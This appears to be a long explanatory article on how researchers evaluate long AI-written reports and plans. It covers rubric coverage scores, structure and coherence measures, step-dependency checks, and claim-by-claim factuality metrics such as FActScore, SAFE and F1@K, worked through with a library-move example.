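| Grok 4.5 | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.5% | 45.8% | 54.3% | 5,298 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, searching Wikipedia | 47.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 2,302 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.1% | 40.0% | 54.1% | 8,987 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.5% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 1,523 |
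| Qwen3.8 Max, searching the web | 36.5% | 31.1% | 44.1% | 3,091 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.0% | 30.4% | 34.8% | 630 |

Claude Opus 5 came first on both breadth and depth. Grok 4.5 came second overall with reports a third as long, while Perplexity's reports were the longest and came sixth, so length doesn't determine the ranking. A longer report still has more chances to meet a criterion, which is why DRBench Pro and Idea2Plan also ran tests with length limits.

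Differences of a point or two mean little, so Qwen3.8 Max with Wikipedia and GPT-5.6 Sol are effectively tied. The researchers first built 720 cases and ran three of the systems on all of them. When they drew random samples of 144 cases, about 97% of the scores were within two points of the score on all 720.

Qwen3.8 Max appears twice because the researchers ran it in two ways. It scored 11 points higher when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which may be partly because the criteria also come from Wikipedia. The seven models that searched this copy are therefore best compared with each other.

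Scores on this benchmark also depend on how much a model searches and which search tools it has. On 24 cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45% with the Wikipedia set-up and 57% in an open-source research system that searched the web and made more than 13 times as many queries.

The scores may also favour Claude Opus 5, because another Claude model chose the links and wrote the requests and criteria. To test this, Huang, Yan and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 build new tasks from the same topics, then compared four systems on ten cases from each version. Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 10.2 to 6.0. All four systems scored lower on the new tasks, which could by itself have shrunk the gaps. But when the researchers adjusted for the spread of scores in each case, the lead over Grok still fell by more than half.

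Claude Opus 5 kept the highest average on the Kimi tasks. Its average rank among the four models was 1.8 and Grok's was 1.9, a difference too small to separate them on ten cases. Claude's lead over Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, the weakest of the four, hardly changed after the adjustment. The choice of model used to build a benchmark can therefore affect which model ranks first when the top scores are close, and a fairer design would use tasks from several model families.

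### Checklists from experts

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists that specialists designed or validated. It has 11 tasks in nine fields, including law, medicine and chemistry. One task is to summarise a legal case from its court documents. The checklist for this task has 26 items, such as the legal basis of the claim and the remedy the plaintiff wants, and experts spent more than ten hours on it. By comparison, the model calls that built DRBench Pro's trees, requests and 44,102 criteria cost about $1,600.

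Every case in a task uses the same checklist, so the experts didn't need to write a new one for each of the 1,050 documents. A person wrote a reference document for each case, which supplies the specific answers. For most tasks, GPT-4o extracts what the reference contains for each checklist item, and the open model Qwen2.5-72B does the same for the output under test. GPT-4o then compares the extracted content. Precision is the share of items for which the reference contains everything in the output, and recall is the share for which the output contains everything in the reference. F1 combines precision and recall.

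The best of the 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 score of 26.8%, although the models' outputs addressed over 67% of the checklist items. Ruan and colleagues conclude that models can produce text that looks complete but is often inaccurate. That is probably true of these models, but the scoring is very strict. An output fails on precision for an item if it adds a true detail missing from the reference, and fails on recall if it leaves out one date. Errors therefore don't account for the whole gap between 67% and 26.8%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

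On one task, models wrote short summaries of companies' environmental, social and governance reports, and those that covered more of the checklist tended to have lower quality, as measured by F1 score. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the models could tell from the structure of the source documents which items to include, but could not identify the information that mattered most to readers.

### Grading detail beyond presence

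"Hire a removal firm" earns the same point as a longer, more specific version, so an evaluator who wants to reward detail has to build detail into the criteria or the scoring scale.

One method is to give each detail its own criterion. If the director asks separately about the firm, the deadline, its experience, the crews and the insurance, the short version meets one of the five criteria and the long version meets all five. However, the removal firm now accounts for five of the plan's 24 criteria instead of one of 20. The director can correct this by averaging the five into a single score, 20% or 100%, and counting that as one criterion among 20, much as Idea2Plan averages within sections.

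Another method is to give partial credit, as in DRBench Pro, where the judge can rate a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A report partially satisfies a criterion if it contains some of the required content but omits something essential, such as a date, a number or a cause. A report that only mentions a related term or discusses the general subject gets no credit.

Judges match human labels less closely when they can award partial credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score against human labels fell from 0.89 with two ratings to 0.81 when partial credit was added as a third, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 0.87 to 0.63. Huang, Yan and colleagues therefore count a partially satisfied criterion as a failure. This makes the score more reliable, but a report with nearly all of the detail a criterion requires gets the same result on that criterion as a report with none.

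A plan can still get credit for covering a topic it only mentions, either because the judge is lenient or because the criterion is too general. For example, a plan whose only reference to insurance is "arrange insurance" would meet the criterion "Does the plan address insurance?" but not "Does the plan say who insures the local-history collection during the move?"

The request can also reveal what is in the rubric. If the director writes that the library must reopen by September, and a criterion in the rubric is that the plan has it reopening by then, a model earns the point by repeating the request. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperGym* that between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets that use rubrics could be inferred from the question alone. They reduced the share to 3.7% in their own dataset of research plans by basing each question on a paper's goal and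 background, and the criteria on its methods and experiments.

In a narrower check, Huang, Yan and colleagues searched 24 of the DRBench Pro requests for the titles of the Wikipedia pages that the criteria cover, and found only eight of 7,385. The requests therefore rarely name the expected content, but the check doesn't measure how much of it a model could guess.

None of these methods shows that a detail is correct. A plan can earn a point for including a deadline even if the date is impossible, unless the criterion specifies acceptable dates or someone checks factual precision separately.

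### When a valid alternative loses points

Suppose the 20 criteria came from a reference plan that closes the library during the move, and five of them only make sense for a closure. One of the five might be "Does the plan give the dates of the closure?" If Plan A keeps the library open, it will fail all five however good it is. Without them, Plan A meets 12 of 15 criteria, or 80%, the same as Plan B's score. A neutral question, such as "Does the plan say how people can borrow books during the move?", would let a plan with either approach earn the point.

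Idea2Plan tries to make its questions neutral in this way. The instructions for writing rubrics forbid questions that require a term or method found only in the reference plan. Specific datasets may appear only as examples, and the judge must accept any suitable alternative. Questions about literature name one paper but allow others, for instance by adding "or similar work on transformer architectures". Eight researchers each checked the rubric for one paper in their own field and rated whether its questions covered the essentials. Average ratings for the rubric's sections ranged from 4.0 to 4.75 out of 5, but they don't show whether a different, equally good plan would pass.

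Researchers can also test a rubric by giving a model the original paper and grading the plan it writes. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues did this with 100 newer papers in a 2026 update, and compared the grades with those of plans that GPT-5.5 wrote from the idea alone. They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a tool for finding and reading papers.

| Section | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Plan written from the paper |
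|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 84.9% | 92.5% | 95.9% |
| Key literature | 17.5% | 40.5% | 89.4% |
| Methods | 81.5% | 91.8% | 98.7% |
| Experiments | 67.3% | 80.5% | 93.5% |
| Resources and ethics | 59.0% | 70.0% | 51.7% |
| Average | 62.0% | 75.1% | 85.8% |

Even a plan written with full access to the paper failed 14% of the rubric, so 100% is not a realistic target. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored about 11 points below that plan, which is a fairer measure than its 25-point gap from a perfect score. It did better than that plan on resources and ethics. Papers often leave out practical matters such as computing time, so a model that follows the paper closely may leave them out too.

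The largest gap is in the literature section, which the researchers read as a sign that models still struggle to find the prior work a good plan needs. Some of the gap could also come from plans that cited different but suitable papers that the judge did not accept as similar. Experts would have to read the rejected citations to find out how often this happened.

Reducing leakage can make the problem worse. When criteria come from a paper's methods and the question doesn't hint at them, more of the criteria may depend on choices that other researchers wouldn't have made. With the same judge, GPT-5.1 scored 62% on Goel and colleagues' test of machine-learning research plans and 37% on the new-methods part of PaperGym, Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The lower score could mean that PaperGym is a harder test of planning, that it rejects more good alternatives, or both.

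The pyramid method handles alternatives better because it uses several references. If two of the four librarians close the library and two keep it open, the steps specific to each approach have a weight of at most 2, while steps that every plan needs have a weight of 4. The method requires three more expert plans for every request.

### Choosing what matters

Completeness scores reward a document for what it includes, but rarely for leaving out what it doesn't need. DRBench Pro's roguelike tree has a criterion about seeds, the starting values from which a game can generate an enormous world. A report from o3 Deep Research explained random dungeons at length but not seeds, so it lost the point. DRBench Pro describes seeds as an optional extension, and a good editor might well have cut them from a report. They are in the rubric because one Wikipedia page links to another.

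Models often leave out material they have already found. In 24 cases, the researchers compared what seven models had retrieved with what they put in their reports. The reports failed to fully meet about 47% of the criteria that the retrieved material had fully met, and the losses were greatest for points far from the main topic. Qwen3.8 Max, for example, kept 88% of the points one link away and 46% of those three links away. The benchmark counts each omission against the report, but a skilled writer would also keep the central points and drop remote ones, so a coverage score can't distinguish good selection from carelessness.

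A rubric with one point per fact doesn't measure how well a report selects what to include. A report that lists its most important finding among 20 minor ones, without emphasizing it, still earns full marks because it contains all 21. A person who judges the report as a whole can take the poor selection into account.

Weights help because a plan loses more points for missing a vital step than for missing a minor one, but they don't penalise a plan for surrounding the vital step with trivia. The director could add a criterion about priorities, such as "Does the first page identify the step most likely to delay the reopening?" The grader needs to know which step that is, so an experienced librarian should identify it before anyone reads the plans.

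## Measuring structure

Structure has three layers, and evaluators measure each differently. Visible formatting is the headings, lists, bold text and tables. Organisation is good when each section serves one purpose, the sections come in a sensible order and the document doesn't repeat itself. Logical structure is how the steps or arguments depend on one another, for example whether a plan has someone measure the library's new shelves before ordering more.

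### Counting formatting

Researchers usually count formatting with a parser, a program that recognises Markdown's symbols. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses one to record whether a response has any headings, lists or emphasis, and how densely lists and emphasis occur. Small counting rules affect the totals. For example, the paper counts bold text inside italics once, and uses a separate search to find bulleted lines that the parser misses.

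Evaluators can measure a plan's structure by counting its headings, list items, bold phrases and tables, and noting its heading depth (the number of heading levels). Longer documents tend to have more of everything, so evaluators should divide the counts by length. A 1,000-word plan with 6 headings and a 2,500-word plan with 15 both have 6 per 1,000 words. Some models write a line of bold text where others use a heading, so it helps to look at a few documents before trusting the totals.

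Models differ in how much formatting they use by default. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics and counted the headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists. GPT-4.1 averaged 6.3 of these per 1,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 6.2, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 1 and GPT-5.4 used none. When Freeburg asked for flowing prose without Markdown, the count fell to zero for every model except Claude Haiku 3.5, whose count was 0.9. The same models would probably use more formatting in a plan than in an essay. A difference that one added instruction can remove is weak evidence that one model organises material better than another.

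Formatting can also change while the content stays the same. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) presented identical facts as plain lines, Markdown sections, prose and a table. The Markdown version took 26% more tokens than the plain lines, and the table took 37% more.

Readers and model judges often prefer formatted answers. The Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, corrects for this preference. Formatting counts describe a document but don't measure its quality, because a task such as planning a library move has no correct number of headings.

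### Rating organisation

A person or a model judge has to read a document to assess its organisation. *SurveyBench* (2025), which tests models on writing academic surveys (articles that review the research in a field), rates whether the outline has a logical hierarchy and whether each chapter keeps to its assigned theme. The presentation checklist in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* includes questions about logical order and transitions, but also about formatting, such as whether parallel points appear in lists and whether the heading syntax is valid. A badly organised report could pass the formatting questions, so the separate answers are more useful than the total.

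Fan and colleagues used a more general method to compare four research systems. In their benchmark, DeepResearch-ReportEval, released in October 2025, GPT-4o reads the research question and the report, then scores the report and gives reasons. For coherence, a 4 means a clear structure, a logical order and smooth transitions, a 2 means a loose structure with unclear connections, and a 0 means no discernible structure. A high score for clarity requires fluent, accurate and consistent wording without redundancy.

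GPT-4o's instructions were to give satisfactory work about 2 and to score above 3 only for substantial reasons. It was more generous than that, giving all four systems averages above 3 for both coherence and clarity. Coherence ranged from 3.15 for Gemini to 3.60 for Perplexity. Clarity ranged from 3.33 for Qwen to 3.50 for Gemini, but these differences are too small to mean much. GPT-4o also gives all the quality scores in one response, so a favourable view of a report's content could raise its score for coherence.

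### Detecting repetition

Fan and colleagues say that a judge reading a whole report often misses repetition. DeepResearch-ReportEval therefore splits the report into paragraphs and has the judge score pairs of them from 0, when almost all the content is repeated, to 4, when almost none is. In the examples the judge receives, two paragraphs that use the Boston Marathon to make different points score 3, while two that make the same points in different words score 1. The report's redundancy score is the average across pairs, so a higher score means less repetition.

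The method leaves out the first and last paragraphs, since some repetition is acceptable in an introduction or conclusion. The number of pairs grows quickly with length, from 45 for 10 paragraphs to 780 for 40, so Fan and colleagues limited the comparison to 30 pairs per report to keep it affordable. Perplexity scored 3.71, OpenAI 3.52, Qwen 3.50 and Gemini 3.15.

An average over pairs of paragraphs can hide a serious repeat. Suppose a plan has 20 paragraphs between the first and the last, and one of them is an exact copy of another. These form 190 pairs, and if the copied pair scores 0 and every other pair scores 4, the average is still 3.98. If the judge sees only 30 random pairs, there is a 16% chance that the copied pair is among them. The method is better at detecting repetition that runs through a whole report, and Gemini's 3.15 suggests that overlap was common in its reports. The judge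 also lists the repeated passages it finds, which would help the library's director more than the score would.

### How closely the scores match experts

Three experts scored 120 reports from Qwen's system. Fan and colleagues then revised the judge's instructions until its scores came close to the experts' averages. The remaining difference averaged 0.31 points for redundancy and 0.72 points for quality. The quality figure covers all five quality ratings, so the difference for coherence alone could be larger or smaller.

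Both figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers measured agreement on the same 120 reports they had used to revise the instructions. All of those reports also came from one system. The gap in coherence between Perplexity and Gemini is only 0.45 points. Averaging over 100 reports cancels out random errors, but it wouldn't correct a consistent bias in the judge towards short reports or bullet points.

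In a second test, the researchers used different models to generate three reports for each of the 120 questions, and experts ranked each set of three. The automatic scores matched the experts' order exactly 61% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from random ordering.

Experts also disagree with one another, especially without detailed criteria. In *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared pairs of research reports. The paper's rubric covers eight aspects of logic, including whether each section has a clear role, whether statements in different sections are compatible and whether the report introduces ideas before relying on them. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.37 without a rubric, 0.67 with general definitions of the eight aspects and 0.71 with questions written for each pair of reports.

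With those tailored questions, kappa was 0.72 for the roles of sections but only 0.42 for internal consistency. Each annotator may have missed different contradictions, since finding one means connecting two statements that can be pages apart.

### Comparing outlines

Another way to assess organisation is to compare a document's outline with one that a person wrote. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) counts headings that match closely in meaning:

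match score = 2 × matching headings ÷ (headings in the human outline + headings in the model's outline)

If a librarian's outline has 6 headings, a model's has 8 and 4 of them match, the score is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of headings, or 8 ÷ 14 = 57%. The paper's system, which uses human outlines as examples, scored 38% on main headings and 22% on second-level headings for computer science surveys, the highest of six systems at both levels. The choice of similarity measure can change which system comes first. When a model judge rated the same outlines for similarity to the human ones on a scale from 1 to 5, a rival system, SurveyX, scored 3.8 and the paper's system scored 3.5.

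A model can inflate a simple count of headings by splitting one topic into several similar ones. *SurGE* (2025) reduces this effect by giving less weight to headings that resemble others in the same outline. Comparing headings with the outline a user asked for also reveals skipped sections, which He and colleagues found in very long outputs.

Counting matching headings ignores their order, so a shuffled outline can get full marks. *Meow* (2025) uses tree edit distance, which counts the headings someone would have to add, remove or rename to turn one outline into the other. The distance also depends on how the headings are nested. *ParaScopes* (2025) is easier to interpret because it rates hierarchy, coverage of key sections and order separately, each from 0 to 3. An outline with the right sections in a random order could score 3 for coverage and 0 for order. Like any comparison with a reference,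 these methods can penalise a good outline that differs from the reference.

A good outline doesn't guarantee a good document either. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) scored outlines from seven writing methods separately from the finished texts. Methods with more faithful outlines tended to produce more relevant and coherent texts, but the rank correlation was only 0.45 to 0.58. A single prompt with no planning stage produced the lowest-rated outlines, yet its finished texts had the highest average on one of the two quality scales, by a margin too small to matter. This evidence is weak because the writing test used only six source texts and the same model wrote and judged everything.

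### Coherence across a long document

A report can lack overall direction even when each paragraph leads smoothly to the next. *Nomad* (2026) describes a system that explores a subject and writes reports. To try to keep a report on course, the system makes the model outline it first, stating a main line of argument for the whole report and for each section.

Simple formulas for coherence can fail to detect when a text wanders. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) calculates local coherence as the average similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences, and global coherence as the average similarity in topic between every pair of sections. Both formulas reward repetition. A plan with identical sections would get the highest possible global score, and shuffling the sections of any plan would not change its global score.

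*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics by damaging the structure of texts to different degrees and comparing the effect with that of harmless rewording. Several common metrics either did not detect the damage or could not distinguish it from rewording. The paper's own metric, CHORD, did better, but it compares whole collections of texts, so the director could not use it to score a single plan.

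Contradictions are easier to define. *Lost in Stories* (2026) records where a generated story establishes a fact, where it contradicts that fact and how far apart the two passages are. The passages tended to be far apart for contradictions about time and place, and close together for confusions of narrative perspective. The study covers fiction, but a plan that gives one reopening date on page 1 and a different one on page 9 has the same kind of fault.

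Longer documents have more room for contradictions, so researchers divide their number by the document's length. This rate can make very long texts look more consistent than they are. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) notes that when a judge reads a story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it reports grows far more slowly than the story, because it can't list them all. The paper's solution is to have the judge list errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking that passage against everything before it.

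### Steps and their prerequisites

Suppose the director receives two short plans for the move, E and F. They have the same three headings and six list items, and differ only in one week number. An evaluator has added the "Needs" column.

| Heading | Step | Needs | Plan E | Plan F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New building | 1. Measure the shelves | – | Week 1 | Week 1 |
| New building | 2. Order extra shelving | Step 1 | Week 2 | Week 2 |
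| New building | 3. Install the extra shelving | Step 2 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
| Old building | 4. Label crates by shelf | Step 1 | Week 5 | Week 5 |
| Old building | 5. Move the books | Steps 3 and 4 | Week 7 | Week 7 |
| Reopening | 6. Open to the public | Step 5 | Week 9 | Week 9 |

Both plans have three headings, six list items, the same outline and the same number of words, so you can't distinguish them by counting these features. But Plan F schedules the books to arrive a week before some of the shelves they need.

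A dependency check finds the problem. The table has six dependencies, counting the two for step 5 separately. Plan E satisfies all six and Plan F satisfies five. A score of 83% would make Plan F look better than it is, because one broken dependency can stop the whole move. It is better to list the violations and ask an expert how serious each one is.

*MATEO* (2026), a benchmark built on recipes, shows how to set up such a check. It classifies one step as coming before another, after it or independent of it. Of the 15 possible pairs in the library example, 13 have a fixed order, either directly or through other steps. The other two pairs are independent, because staff can label crates before or after anyone orders or installs shelving. A grader who insisted on one exact sequence would penalise good plans. The dependencies must also not form a circle, because nobody could carry out a plan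 in which step 3 depended on step 5 and step 5 depended on step 3.

Evaluators also have to separate real dependencies from steps that only tend to follow one another. *FABLE* (2025) tests for a dependency by asking whether skipping one step would make a later one invalid. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) gives at most 0.25 out of 1 to an answer that mentions only the order of two steps and not the condition that makes the later one possible. For example, "The movers come after the crates are labelled" gives only the order, while "The movers need the labels to know which shelf each crate belongs to" explains the dependency.

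Model judges can miss gaps in reasoning. Zhao and colleagues inserted specific faults into reports and checked whether judges still preferred the damaged versions. OpenAI's o3 was relatively poor at detecting a missing explanation or a jump between neighbouring points, and the researchers suggest that it filled the gaps itself. For a plan, extracting the dates and comparing them with a list of dependencies is safer than asking a judge whether the plan seems logical. The list should allow for plans that don't need a step, such as one that reuses the old shelves.

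### AdvPlan-Bench's measures for plans

*AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, August 2026) calculates three structural measures automatically. It tests plans against an opponent's responses in 150 invented scenarios, including evacuations and air-defence operations. The plans are chains of labelled actions, which software can analyse more easily than prose.

The first measure, path optionality, is the share of steps with a conditional branch, such as "if the building is late, put the books in storage" in a library plan. Vertex parsimony is the number of unique events divided by the total number of events, where events with the same asset, action and category count as repeats. Worldline completion is the share of assets that the plan follows from a starting state, such as deploying or preparing, to an end state, such as returning or withdrawing.

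| Measure | Starting plans | Plans selected after criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with conditional branches | 9.9% | 0% |
| Unique events as a share of all events | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Assets followed from start to end state | 0% | 20.7% |

Five automated planners propose variants, simulated opponents respond, and the two strongest variants get an extra action to counter the main threat. The plans selected through this procedure followed more assets to an end state but had no conditional branches.

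Kapanova and colleagues call the measures "intentionally conservative proxies" and warn that the benchmark provides no evidence about the quality of real decisions. They interpret the low share of completed assets as a weakness in their plan generator. They produced the plans with fixed rules and random sampling, not live language models, so the values can't serve as a baseline for what a current model would write.

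The measures could also mislead the director. Moving 80,000 books takes many nearly identical trips, which would lower the share of unique events without making the plan worse. More branches aren't always better, because a fallback is useful only where something might go wrong. Plans E and F would score the same on all three measures, because none of the measures accounts for whether the steps are in the right order.

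### Resources, responsibilities and stopping conditions

Some checks apply to almost any plan and don't need a reference plan. Besides looking at prerequisites, the director could ask:

- Does each step have the people, money and equipment it needs, and does the plan use anything in two places at once? Two removal crews can't clear three floors on the same morning if each floor needs its own crew.
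- Who is responsible for each step, and who takes over if that person is away?
- What would make the staff pause the move, switch to a fallback or declare a step finished? For example, they might stop unloading if the new floor fails its inspection.

A plan can pass a yes/no version of these checks and still not be useful. "The director is responsible for every step" assigns every task but probably gives one person too much to do. The grader should compare the answers with one another and with the schedule. If the same person has to supervise both the loading and the unloading at 9 a.m. on Monday, the plan has a structural fault even though it assigns every responsibility.

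### What a template hides

Giving every model the same headings makes their plans easier to compare. The director can read two budget sections side by side, and differences in layout are less likely to influence a judge. But the template also supplies some of the structure that the models would otherwise have to choose themselves.

*Deep-Reporter* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from expert reports, with tasks that come with outlines and checklists. A model that writes from such an outline still has to find evidence and explain it well, but doesn't have to decide what the sections should be.

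Models can differ in how much they vary the structure of their reports, a difference that a required template would hide. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 tended to use one standard format when it assessed academic articles, while ChatGPT 4o and 4o-mini used highly varied structures. Gemma's consistency makes its reports easier to compare, but the format may not have suited every article.

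Instructions for individual sections can also affect length. In *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026), a limit of 500 to 800 words per section draft led two automated systems to produce surveys about a third shorter than human ones. Their length mostly reflects this limit, not how much the models would have written without it.

A template can hide a logical fault or help prevent one. Plans E and F group steps by building, so a reader could easily miss that the books move before the shelves are ready. If the steps were grouped by week, "Move the books" would appear above "Install the extra shelving", and the mistake would be obvious. A required section called "When to stop the move" makes it likely that every plan will include a stopping condition, even plans from models that would otherwise have omitted one.

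The director could request some plans with a template and some without. If one model's plans are better organised only without a template, that model is probably better at choosing and ordering sections. If its plans are better organised both with and without one, the template doesn't remove all of the difference between the models.

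## How length relates to accuracy

In Plan A, 90% of the checkable claims are correct, compared with 80% in Plan B, which is two and a half times as long. One pair of plans can't show whether the greater length caused the lower precision, because Plan B's model may have less information about moving libraries. Results from studies in which one model writes texts of different lengths seem to conflict with results from studies that compare many models on the same questions, partly because the two kinds of study measure accuracy differently.

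### Checking a document claim by claim

A long document usually contains both true and false statements, so evaluators divide it into small claims and check each one. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied this method to biographies. A model splits each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against a Wikipedia page. The score is the share of facts that the page supports.

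*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of FActScore. One biography of Lanny Flaherty contained the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention this, so FActScore counts it as an error, although the film's page confirms it. And if the model shortens the statement to "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", the checker can't identify the film.

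SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses both problems. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, drops facts that are irrelevant to the request and checks the rest with Google searches, five per fact by default. In Zhao, Liu and colleagues' test, SAFE took nearly 29 minutes and cost 49 cents for a single response.

A third method, VeriScore (2024), extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences for context, so it doesn't need the rewriting step. In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues) used it to compare five ways of training models to be more factual. The newest checkers are designed to avoid repeated work. *EAVer* (2026) describes a system that groups related claims, searches for evidence only when it isn't confident enough to judge a claim directly, and stores that evidence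 for later claims.

These checkers reject true claims more often than they accept false ones. Two members of Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If a search finds no evidence for a true claim, the claim counts as an error, so measured precision is probably too low. Precision also depends on the source of evidence. When the researchers checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and their ranking changed. Precision scores from different checkers therefore can't be compared.

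Research reports are harder to check than biographies. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to label claims from such reports. Working without assistance, the specialists correctly labelled only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of auditing verdicts instead of labelling each claim once. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out that checking citations isn't enough either, because a cited source can support a wrong claim and some claims have no citation. Its checker looks for outside evidence on the whole report.

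### Why precision alone rewards saying little

A model can raise its precision by leaving out everything it is unsure of. Amatya and colleagues saw an extreme case with a training method called FAITH, which uses short question-and-answer data. The model's biographies averaged 274 words before this training and three words after it. The FAITH-trained model had the highest precision of the six versions they compared, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but its biographies averaged 0.4 correct claims instead of 12.

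Answers with no checkable claims make this worse, because their precision is undefined (zero divided by zero). Amatya and colleagues scored it as 0. On a set of general instructions, FAITH's precision was 10% under this rule and 78% when they excluded those answers.

Some benchmarks still measure factuality by precision, including *DailyReport* (2026), which tests research systems on everyday search tasks. A system could improve that score by writing less, so the number of correct claims is also useful. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows both. GPT-5 with thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and the older o3 made 7.7, while the share of incorrect claims was 4.5% for GPT-5 and 12.7% for o3. The difference in correct claims is much too small to explain the drop in errors.

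### F1@K

F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE, combines precision with the number of correct claims. If a document makes T claims and S of them are correct, then

precision = S ÷ T

recall = min(1, S ÷ K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The evaluator chooses the target K, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes as the number of correct claims expected in the domain. Recall can't exceed 1, so correct claims beyond K don't raise it, but incorrect claims still lower precision.

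Plan A has 36 correct claims out of 40, and Plan B has 80 out of 100.

| | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, K = 64 | 0.90 | 36 ÷ 64 = 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Plan B, K = 64 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Plan A, K = 32 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Plan B, K = 32 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |

Plan B is clearly better if the director wants 64 correct facts, but Plan A is better if 32 are enough, because it reaches that target with a smaller share of errors. The plans tie at K = 41. A plan of one true sentence would have an F1@64 of only 0.03.

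The ranking therefore depends on how much the evaluator thinks the reader wants. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the responses they are comparing, so adding several long-winded models raises K and increases the penalty for short answers. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. The director would do better to choose K before reading the plans, or to report the scores for several values. K might be 20 for a summary written for the library's board and 80 for the staff's working plan.

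F1@K also credits true claims that don't help the reader. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, about two fifths of the long responses contained correct claims that didn't address the request. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. These drops are probably overestimates, because the model that judged relevance was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues left out relevance filtering because they saw no completely irrelevant statements and earlier work had found that the filter removed useful ones.

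VeriScore also counts repeated claims. If the checker doesn't remove duplicates, printing Plan A twice would raise its F1@64 from 0.69 to 0.95 without adding any useful content.

An evaluator can list the facts that a good answer needs, instead of counting any correct claim towards a target. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calculates recall as the share of the listed facts that the answer covers, and can give important facts more weight. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) does something similar with briefings about motor races, using race data as the record of what happened. Repeating facts or adding true but irrelevant claims cannot raise this kind of recall, but using a list brings back the problem of choosing what belongs on it.

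### Asking one model for longer texts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people at five lengths, from about 100 to 500 words, changing only the requested length. They did the same with descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They checked each fact with their own method, which searches Wikipedia first and uses Google only if Wikipedia doesn't support the fact. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 facts, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore.

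| Requested length | Precision, biographies | Precision, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| 500 words | 90.5% | 96.9% |

The share of incorrect facts in biographies rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500 words. If the number of facts is proportional to length, a 500-word biography has nearly five times as many correct facts as a 100-word one and between eight and nine times as many errors.

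The researchers then tested three possible causes. One was error propagation, in which one mistake leads to others because the model builds on what it has already written. To test this, they changed a correct opening sentence into a false one, for example by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 1942 to July 1943, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision across all the text after the opening was slightly higher than with the correct sentence. In ordinary biographies, an error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong but had no measurable effect on later facts.

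The researchers also tested whether a model gets less accurate simply because it has already written more text, and found almost no effect. They asked for biographies that began with a section of varying length on the person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. They scored only the career section, and its precision stayed between about 92% and 93% however long the first section was.

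The remaining explanation was that longer biographies use up the facts GPT-4o can state reliably and have to include less reliable details. The researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split equally between two, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two topics. For early life and personal life, for instance, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%.

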